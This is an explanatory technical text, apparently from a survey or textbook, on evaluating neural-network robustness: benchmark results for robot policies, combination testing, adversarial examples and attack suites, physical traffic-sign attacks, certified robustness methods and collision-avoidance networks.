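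Developers usually train their models only on the standard LIBERO tasks before running LIBERO-Plus. As *StarVLA-α* (2026) explains, the score then measures whether the learned behaviour transfers to altered scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a newer model this way, which completed 96.75 per cent of the standard tasks and 80.03 per cent of the variants. The model completed 94.9 per cent of the variants with changed lighting, but only 65.7 per cent of those with a moved camera and 60.8 per cent of those with a different starting position. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so these gaps alone do not prove what caused the failures.

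Overall scores can hide near-total failure in one condition. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus, yet succeeded in only 9.8 per cent of cases after a camera change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent, with 96.2 per cent from changed starting positions, 60.9 per cent under camera changes and 58.4 per cent with rearranged objects. The overall figure is hard to reconcile with the category figures. If the test used the benchmark's standard number of variants in each category, the overall rate could not exceed about 83 per cent, even with a perfect score for image noise.

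The wrist camera explains some of the apparent robustness, because it moves with the arm and keeps a close view of the object when testers move the main camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still completed between 43 and 67 per cent of tasks using the wrist camera. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blocks the wrist camera in training and testing, both in simulation and on a real robot, to isolate the effect of moving the main camera. Its scores are not comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus scores. A real robot may well keep its wrist camera, so testers should also measure performance with both cameras working.

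Fei and colleagues also investigated why rewording the instructions reduced success rates relatively little. They gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success rate hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks. When they changed the instructions to name a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task. The model had passed many of the rewording tests because the words had little effect on its actions. Testers should therefore pair each test in which the correct output must stay the same with one in which it must change.

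### Altered images and real conditions

Developers can improve a model's score by training it on the same kinds of change that testers use. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would perform from more distant viewpoints. The improvement carried over only weakly to changes in the arm's starting position, which the new data did not include. Success there rose from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

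Testers can keep some conditions out of training to check whether a network handles ones it has not seen. *BIRD*, for example, trains networks to withstand 15 types of image corruption, uses them to teach other networks, and tests those on four new types, one from each group of corruptions. But a network that handles one artificial blur after training on another may still fail on images taken through a wet windscreen.

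Real conditions change many things at once. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas a simple filter may whiten the whole picture evenly. On a foggy road, drivers also switch on their lights, and pedestrians may wear heavier coats. These are all examples of distribution shift. With altered images, testers can compare the same scene with and without fog, and so attribute a drop in performance to the fog. With real recordings, the foggy images may come from a different town than the clear ones, and testers can't choose how thick the fog is.

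The available results are mixed on whether gains in robustness to artificial damage carry over to natural changes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) cites earlier work in which common perturbations improved classifiers' performance on data unlike their training data. *DINOv3* (2025) compares the image network of that name with others. The network was the most robust to the artificial damage in ImageNet-C, but it finished slightly behind another network, PE, on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two collections of deliberately difficult photographs. Because the networks differ in many other ways, this comparison cannot show that robustness to artificial damage caused DINOv3's strong results on the difficult photographs.

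Artificial tests may also underestimate how well a system would perform in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it assumes that a model has no information about a corruption even after encountering it repeatedly. A system that adapts during an hour of rain could perform better than its score on single rainy images suggests. This objection is weaker for a safety-critical network with frozen weights, unless another part of the system adjusts the network's input.

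A sensible compromise is to use altered images to search widely for failures, then record a smaller set of real images in the conditions that matter most. If a detector finds 92 per cent of pedestrians in artificial fog but only 80 per cent in real fog of the same visibility, the artificial fog is too easy, and engineers should not rely on other results from it until they correct it.

### Combinations of conditions

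A car can encounter fog, darkness and a dirty lens at the same time. Eight conditions at four levels each give $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations, and testers would have to run a full set of images through the network for each one. Pairwise testing reduces this number by requiring only that, for any two conditions, every combination of their levels appears in at least one test.

With three conditions at two levels, four tests are enough:

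| Test | Weather | Light | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Clean |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Dirty |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Dirty |
| 4 | Fog | Night | Clean |

A pairwise test plan includes every pair of levels from different conditions at least once, such as fog at night, fog with a dirty lens, and night with a dirty lens. The eight conditions above have 448 such pairs. Covering them takes at least 16 tests, and 32 are enough. Testers can also describe an existing test set by reporting how many of the 448 pairs it contains.

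The small table never combines fog, night and a dirty lens. Arif and colleagues explain that the method assumes most failures come from interactions between a few conditions. In conventional software, this often means finding the two settings that together trigger a bug. A neural network's score can instead drop a little with each added condition and fall below the requirement only when three or four occur together.

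If changes in conditions acted independently, testers could multiply a system's scores under each change to get its score under all of them. In an example from Arif and colleagues, a network is right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time under three separate changes, so they would expect it to be right $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 50.4$ per cent of the time under all three. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model, with 2,000 trials for each test. It succeeded in 85.75 per cent of trials with a new background and 57.3 per cent with a moved camera. The product of these scores is 49.1 per cent, but the model succeeded in only 37.7 per cent of trials with both changes. All 15 pairs scored below the product of their single scores, and in 12 of them the interaction was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Multiplying scores from separate tests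 would therefore have made this robot look safer than it was.

TestifAI uses the results for pairs of changes to predict the results for larger combinations. Arif and colleagues applied three changes to each of five tasks, which included traffic-sign recognition and the Quora questions. Each change could be absent or at one of five levels, giving 216 combinations. They measured the 91 with at most two changes and used the results to train a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. The random forest predicted the scores for the 125 combinations with all three changes. Predictions were better when they started by measuring combinations of one or two changes than when they measured the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

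Leaving out those 125 combinations saved 58 per cent of the network runs. TestifAI can also stop a test early once its score has settled, which raised the saving to 83 per cent for traffic signs but made no difference for the Quora questions. The paper summarises the saving as 60 to 80 per cent and the aggregate error as under 7 per cent. A further experiment with four changes had 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 had at most two changes. Predictions from those 171 had a similar average error to those in the experiments with three changes.

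The aggregate error understates how inaccurate the predictions can be in the conditions that matter most. More than 90 per cent of predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured score, but this count includes the 91 combinations that the forest was trained on. If all the larger errors fell among the other 125, they could affect about one in six of those. Where all three changes were at level 3 or higher, the average error was as high as 10.9 points on one task. With an error of that size, a predicted detection rate of 95 per cent could mean an actual rate of 84 per cent. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a positive error means overestimation or underestimation, so it is unclear from its description whether the predictions err on the safe side.

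Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when three changes interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal, and found that adding a modest number of three-way tests improved the predictions. Testers could choose these from the combinations that are common in the operational profile or likely to cause the most harm. For the eight conditions above, with "absent" as one of the four levels, they would need to measure only the 277 combinations with at most two active conditions. They would predict the results for the other 65,259, most of which involve five or more simultaneous changes, although Arif and colleagues tested combinations of no more than four.

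## Searching for the worst-case input

When testers add fog or blur to images, they choose the change in advance and measure its average effect. In a worst-case test, they set only limits on the change, and a program searches within those limits for the change that most degrades the model's output. If the search finds a change that makes the model fail, the altered input is called an adversarial example. In an image, the change can be too slight for a person to notice.

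### The search as a maximisation

For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, a network $f_w$ with frozen weights and the same loss $\ell$ as in training, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the most that any value may change. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps, or about 3 per cent of the range. The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same, because without a budget the program could replace a picture of a ship with a picture of a horse.

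Researchers also use other limits, such as the number of pixels that may change or the sum of all the changes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that resists faint changes spread over the whole image can still be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

Most searches use the gradient, as training does, but they leave the weights alone and adjust the image to raise the loss. The textbook version, projected gradient descent, works like this:

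1. Start with the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. For every colour value, work out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Shift every value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or left the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network gives a wrong answer or the allotted steps run out.

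In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the pulling back, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x_t),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

Many slight changes to an input can add up to a large effect. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If the score for the right answer is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, then moving each value by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each value moves just as far in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only 0.017. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a network can pass a test with random noise and fail a directed search for harmful changes of the same size.

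### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. If $\delta^*(x_i)$ is the smallest change that makes the network wrong on image $x_i$ (zero if it is already wrong), the robust accuracy over $N$ images is

$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert \delta^*(x_i) \rVert > \varepsilon\big],$$

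where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A search cannot be relied on to find the smallest harmful change. As Scionis and colleagues explain, it returns some harmful change, whose size $d(x_i)$ is at least that of $\delta^*(x_i)$. Putting $d(x_i)$ into the formula therefore gives a score that is either correct or too high.

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and a search finds adversarial examples for 350 of those 950. The remaining 600 give a measured robust accuracy of 60 per cent. The true figure cannot be higher, but it could be lower, even zero, because the search may have missed adversarial examples for those 600 images.

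A mathematical proof can set a lower limit on a network's robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to resist adversarial examples, lists a small network for which searches found no adversarial example on 32.64 per cent of the images. A proof shows that none exists for 32.24 per cent, so the true figure lies between the two. But this network classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and most networks on the leaderboard have no such proof.

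Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests a small network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy was about 47 per cent at 8/255, 33 per cent at 12/255, 22 per cent at 16/255 and 11 per cent at 32/255. The budget can also change how networks rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied it under a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. They recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget instead of a single point.

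### Defences that later searches broke

A search that follows the gradient can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten. A tiny change to a value then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Yet a change of 8 steps would often alter the rounded value, and might still alter the answer.

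Many published defences turned out to be weak. RobustBench lists four from 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is between 0 and 1.35 per cent. Another defence from 2020, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest outputs in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. It scored 18.5 per cent against a standard set of these searches, which researchers call attacks. Repeating two of the attacks, one of them from 30 starting points, reduced the score to 7.4 per cent. An attack designed for this defence reduced the accuracy of a different network that used it to 0.16 per cent.

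Researchers responded with standard attack suites, so that developers could no longer test their own defences with a weak search. The best known, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Three use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and uses only the network's outputs, so a zero gradient does not stop it.

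With a fixed suite, developers can end up with a defence that resists those four attacks and no others. In an adaptive evaluation, someone studies how a particular defence works and designs a search against it. RobustBench describes such evaluations as valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. It therefore runs AutoAttack on every network, accepts adaptive results from outsiders, and publishes the lowest score anyone has found. It also excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image, because these often make gradient searches harder without making the network more robust.

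Several apparent gains in robustness disappeared under adaptive attacks. In each row below, developers added a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations inside the network, and the Neural ODE block is a layer designed to settle into a stable state. The figures are robust accuracies at 8/255.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
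|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four components appeared to help under AutoAttack, but the robustness of all four networks then fell below that of the originals. The apparent gains are therefore unsupported. This does not prove that the components do harm, because researchers may not have attacked the original networks as hard.

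Automated checks can catch some of these cases. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a check for gradient masking detected 11 of 12 known examples, though 12 is a small sample. Scionis and colleagues also built new suites from a larger pool of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used in the design. With the most queries, the new suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 under the limit used in the table above. The differences were small, and the researchers judged both suites against the best result from their own pool, so an attack outside that pool could lower every score.

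### Current scores and their cost in accuracy

In April 2026 the leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. RobustBench also has a list for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for four strong networks on a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Swin-L scored highest.

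| Images | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The most successful method is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. An influential version from 2018 scores 44.04 per cent on the CIFAR-10 list. The current leader trains on far more images, including 300 million synthetic ones.

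The ordinary network in the table is a weak standard of comparison. The leader is only about one percentage point less accurate than that network on unaltered images, but it makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on them as the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons used a similar design because no figure for the same one was available.

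These scores are for networks that sort photographs into classes, using budgets set by benchmark convention. None of them measures the robustness of a safety function. A developer of a pedestrian detector would have to choose a budget that fits the ways someone could interfere with the camera or the scene, then run the search on the detector itself.

### Altered objects on the road

Someone who alters a road sign cannot control each pixel that reaches the network. The sign appears small at first and grows as the car approaches, the angle changes, and sunlight or shadow alters the colours. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Researchers therefore look for an alteration that works across a range of views:

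$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $t$ is a view with a certain distance, angle and light, $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over such views, and $S$ is the set of permitted alterations. This set often limits the area that may change, for example to a sticker of a certain size, because faint patterns tend to disappear in printing and photography. People can often see the result, though they may take it for dirt or decoration.

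*The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a test in which researchers printed signs with altered edges and photographed them from several distances and angles. Some still fooled research classifiers, including classifiers the researchers had not designed the pattern for. The prints were on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, and the classifiers were not part of a car.

A road test on production cars is stronger evidence. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of commercial sign-recognition systems from leading car brands. The researchers placed their images in front of the car or beside its path and drove past each one ten times. A pass counted as a success if the car recognised the sign they had chosen and so displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign. They report a success rate of 97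 per cent. Between passes, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that a sign remembered from one pass could not count as a success in the next.

The test took place on one sunny afternoon, so it provides no evidence about rain or darkness. The researchers measured what the car displayed, and a wrong speed limit on a dashboard is much less dangerous than a car that brakes because of it. Whether the car would brake depends on how the rest of the system uses the reading. Still, the result shows that such attacks can work outside research networks.

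### The dispute over relevance to safety

Safety analysis traditionally deals with accidental causes of failure, such as worn parts, bad weather and human error, so on one view developers can leave adversarial examples to security specialists. Rain and sensor noise do not follow the gradient, and as in the weighted-sum example, random changes do far less harm than directed ones of the same size. Robust training can also make a network less accurate on ordinary images. If nobody ever attacks the system, that exposes the people around it to more errors for little benefit.

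Others argue that adversarial examples reveal a fault that matters even if nobody exploits it. If an invisible pattern can make a network mistake a pedestrian for clear road, the network relies on features that have little to do with pedestrians. A new camera or a different image format might disturb the same features. This is a good reason to investigate, but an adversarial example alone does not show which natural changes would cause a failure, or how often.

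Passing the test does not show that a network relies on sensible features either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images to which two adversarially trained networks gave different answers with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time, but the average across the two had to be 50 per cent because each person's choice matched exactly one of them. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust networks not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

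The stronger argument for including adversarial examples is that developers often cannot rule out attackers. Anyone can try to fool a car's camera by putting up a printed sign on a public road, without touching the car. The law can also require resilience to attacks. Nolte and colleagues explain that the EU Artificial Intelligence Act separates accidental errors and faults, in Article 15(4), from deliberate attempts to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, in Article 15(5). High-risk systems subject to that article must be resilient to both, so showing that a system copes with fog does not meet the second requirement. Attacks matter less for a camera inside a factory that only trained staff can enter.

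### What developers must show in either case

The assurance method that Schnitzer and colleagues applied to a driverless train has pass-or-fail requirements, but it allows either position. The researchers excluded attacks for the network that finds the track in camera images. Instead of an attack test, the method then requires a written argument that robustness against attacks is unnecessary, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways.

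They give two reasons for the exclusion. The train's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible, and they say that even academics question the benefit of testing for it. The second reason is weak because they support it with a 2017 paper on attacks, which cannot show whether defences developed since then are useful. The first could be enough, but it needs more detail. They mention both pixel-level changes, which would normally require access to the camera's data, and patterns placed in the scene, which might require only a poster beside the line. To make a convincing argument, they would need to assess the two separately, explain what could happen if an attack succeeded, and list the changes that would require them to reconsider the exclusion, such as a new route with easier access to the track.

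The general process that Schnitzer and colleagues describe indicates what the opposite choice would involve, though they do not work it out. Developers would have to define the possible attacks, choose a measure and a threshold in advance, and improve the system until it met the threshold. In an invented example, the track detector's output might have to overlap the true track by a stated amount when someone places a printed panel of up to one square metre beside the line, at any distance from 20 to 200 metres in daylight. The developers would also need evidence of a strong search, including attacks adapted to this detector and preferably run by people who did not build it. Even then, without a proof, they could claim only that the search had found no failure.

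Testers still need to search for bad cases when attackers are excluded. Schnitzer and colleagues separately require an analysis that looks for unknown conditions in which the detector performs poorly, and the detector must reach a minimum score on the examples this analysis produces. A program could search combinations of brightness, contrast and camera angle for the lowest score, and any failure it found could occur without an attacker.

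## Proving that no input in a region causes failure

If a search finds no adversarial example, a stronger search might still find one. Engineers can sometimes settle the matter with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated region. Researchers call this guarantee certified robustness. Usually the claim is a stability property, in which the network's decision $f$ stays the same for every image within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of a chosen image $x$:

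$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof.

Even a small region holds far too many images to test one by one, so a verifier, the program that searches for the proof, has to analyze all of them together. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that causes a failure) or no answer.

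### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_2 - h_1.$$

Suppose a positive $y$ means "brake". At $x = (1,\ 0.5)$ the hidden neurons give 0.5 and 1.5, so $y = 1$. The task is to prove that $y$ stays positive when each input may change by up to $\varepsilon$.

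The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible value of every quantity through the network. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

1. $x_1$ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and $x_2$ in [0.4, 0.6].
2. $x_1 - x_2$ therefore lies in [0.3, 0.7] and $x_1 + x_2$ in [1.3, 1.7]. Both are positive, so these are also the ranges of $h_1$ and $h_2$.
3. $y$ is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

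Every value in [0.6, 1.4] is positive, so a few additions have proved the claim for infinitely many inputs.

For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the same steps put $h_1$ in [0, 1.1], $h_2$ in [0.9, 2.1] and $y$ in [−0.2, 2.1]. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that $y$ stays positive. It isn't a counterexample either, since the true range of $y$ is [0.4, 1.6]. The lower bound of −0.2 combines $h_2 = 0.9$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$, with $h_1 = 1.1$, which requires $x_1 = 1.3$, and no input has both. For this network the interval method gives a lower bound of $1 - 4\varepsilon$, so it can prove that $y$ is positive only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.25, although this is true for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

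### Exact solvers

An exact solver treats a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately. For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $h_2$ is always on, so only $h_1$ needs two cases:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = 2x_2$, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which lies between 1.4 and 1.6.

Since $y$ is positive in both cases, the claim holds. Some solvers do this with logic and arithmetic together (satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT). Others use mixed-integer programming, in which a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1 represents the choice. If a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $h$ has to satisfy

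$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

With $a = 1$ these conditions force $h = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $h = 0$. The solver then looks for the lowest $y$ that satisfies all the conditions.

Such proofs are difficult because there are up to $2^n$ cases to consider if $n$ neurons can switch within the region. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, the verifiers that can handle large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. They never prove a false claim, but they sometimes fail to prove a true one.

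### Bound propagation and abstract interpretation

Interval bounds are the crudest form of bound propagation. A tighter form keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs, by enclosing every neuron that can switch between two straight lines. In the example, $z = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and over that range

$$z \;\le\; h_1 \;\le\; \tfrac{11}{12}\,(z + 0.1).$$

Putting the upper line into $y = x_1 + x_2 - h_1$ gives

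$$y \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 - \tfrac{11}{120},$$

which is lowest at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, where it equals 0.35. The lower line gives $y \le 2x_2 \le 1.6$. The proof now succeeds because most of $x_1$ cancels out before anyone puts in its lowest or highest value.

Abstract interpretation is an older technique for analysing programs, in which a tool calculates with simple shapes that contain all the possible values. Gehr and colleagues brought it to image networks in 2018 with a tool called AI², according to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026). An interval is one such shape. AI² uses zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre $c$ plus a set of directions, the columns of a matrix $G$, with free movement along each:

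$$\{\, c + G e \;:\; e \in [-1, 1]^n \,\}.$$

In the example, $x_1 = 1 + 0.3e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.3e_2$. Since $e_1$ appears in both hidden neurons, it largely cancels when the network subtracts one neuron from the other. The tool adds a third direction, $e_3$, for the error from treating $h_1$ as a straight line, and gets $y = 0.996 + 0.025e_1 + 0.575e_2 - 0.046e_3$.

| Method, for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Range of $y$ | Proves that $y$ is positive? |
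|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 to 2.1 | No |
| Zonotope | 0.35 to 1.64 | Yes |
| Pairs of lines | 0.35 to 1.6 | Yes |
| Exact, by cases | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes |

Verifiers can also combine fast bounds with case analysis, a strategy called branch and bound. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and recomputes them for each part. Cutting the range of $x_1$ at 1.0 is enough here, because plain intervals then give $y \ge 0.1$ in both halves. Splitting the input ranges works well when there are only a few inputs. For an image with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split on whether individual neurons are on or off.

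### Randomised smoothing

All these methods need the network's weights, and their bounds tend to loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, developers build a new classifier $g$ around the network $f$. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ gives answer A on at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies, and no other answer on more than a share $p_B$, then the answer of $g$ stays the same for every image within the radius

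$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The radius is an $\ell_2$ distance. The theorem works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies with answer A can fall only by a limited amount.

Nobody can calculate these shares exactly, so developers estimate them from samples, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $f$ reports a pedestrian in all of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share is at least $0.001^{1/1000} = 0.9931$. Using this bound as $p_A$ and setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would be about 0.95. At this confidence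 level, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong on average.

A radius of 0.62 would allow every colour value in a 32 by 32 image to change by almost 3/255 at once. In a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 colour values, the same radius would allow each value to change by less than half of 1/255. Adding more noise increases the radius only if the network still classifies the noisy copies correctly.

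The guarantee also applies only to $g$, not to the original network, so a car would have to run $g$ on the road. At ten images a second and 1,000 copies of each, the network would have to run 10,000 times a second. The vote on the road is a sample too, so $g$ should return no answer when the result is close.

### Collision-avoidance tables and Reluplex

Aircraft collision avoidance has been the main test case for proofs because its networks are small and their inputs have physical meanings. ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that now tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after its designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, the table of turn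 advice for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, still exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the tables. The early ACAS Xu set has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

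Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, the first SMT solver designed for neural networks, and used it in 2017 to check these networks against ten safety properties. One property requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" in any encounter where the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

The ten properties are still a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 cases, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six on a single network each. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools decided every case within a limit of about two minutes. They proved that the network satisfies the property in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

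### Safety Nets

A network that satisfied all ten properties could still give different advice from the original table in encounters that the properties do not cover. A Safety Net handles these differences by adding a small lookup table to the network. Engineers compare the network with the original table at every grid point (every combination of values in the table) and store the correct advice for each mismatch in the lookup table. The system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

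*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, applies this to two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which gives turn advice, and VCAS, which gives advice on climbing and descending. The researchers trained the networks on every grid point and tested them on the same points. This is acceptable here because the aim is to memorise a finite table, which has no entries for other inputs, but it would be a serious mistake for a pedestrian detector.

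| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the lookup table, both systems give the right advice at every grid point. On a workstation, they took less than a tenth of a millisecond per answer, which is much faster than the rate of about one answer a second that ACAS X needs.

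The memory savings are less convincing. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations; HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft. At a similar spacing, the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. A fairer comparison would be with a plain list of the correct advice at each grid point of the simplified systems. At one byte per point, that list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than either Safety Net. The researchers estimate that denser storage would cut the VCAS list to about 20 MiB. A Safety Net may well save memory on the full ACAS Xu grid, but nobody has shown this yet.

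A check at every grid point also leaves out the points in between. Take a network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - 20\big[\max(0, x - 0.4) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5) + \max(0, x - 0.6)\big].$$

The output is 1 at every whole number but −1 at $x = 0.5$, so a check of all the whole numbers would find no fault. In HCAS, the bearing of the other aircraft takes 41 values around the full circle. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, which is wide enough for a similar dip between them.

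The 2026 system avoids the dips by rounding each encounter to the nearest grid point, so it never runs the network on a point in between. But the advice for the nearest grid point may not be right for the actual encounter. The original system interpolates between neighbouring grid points, so the two systems can disagree near the line where the best advice changes from left to right.

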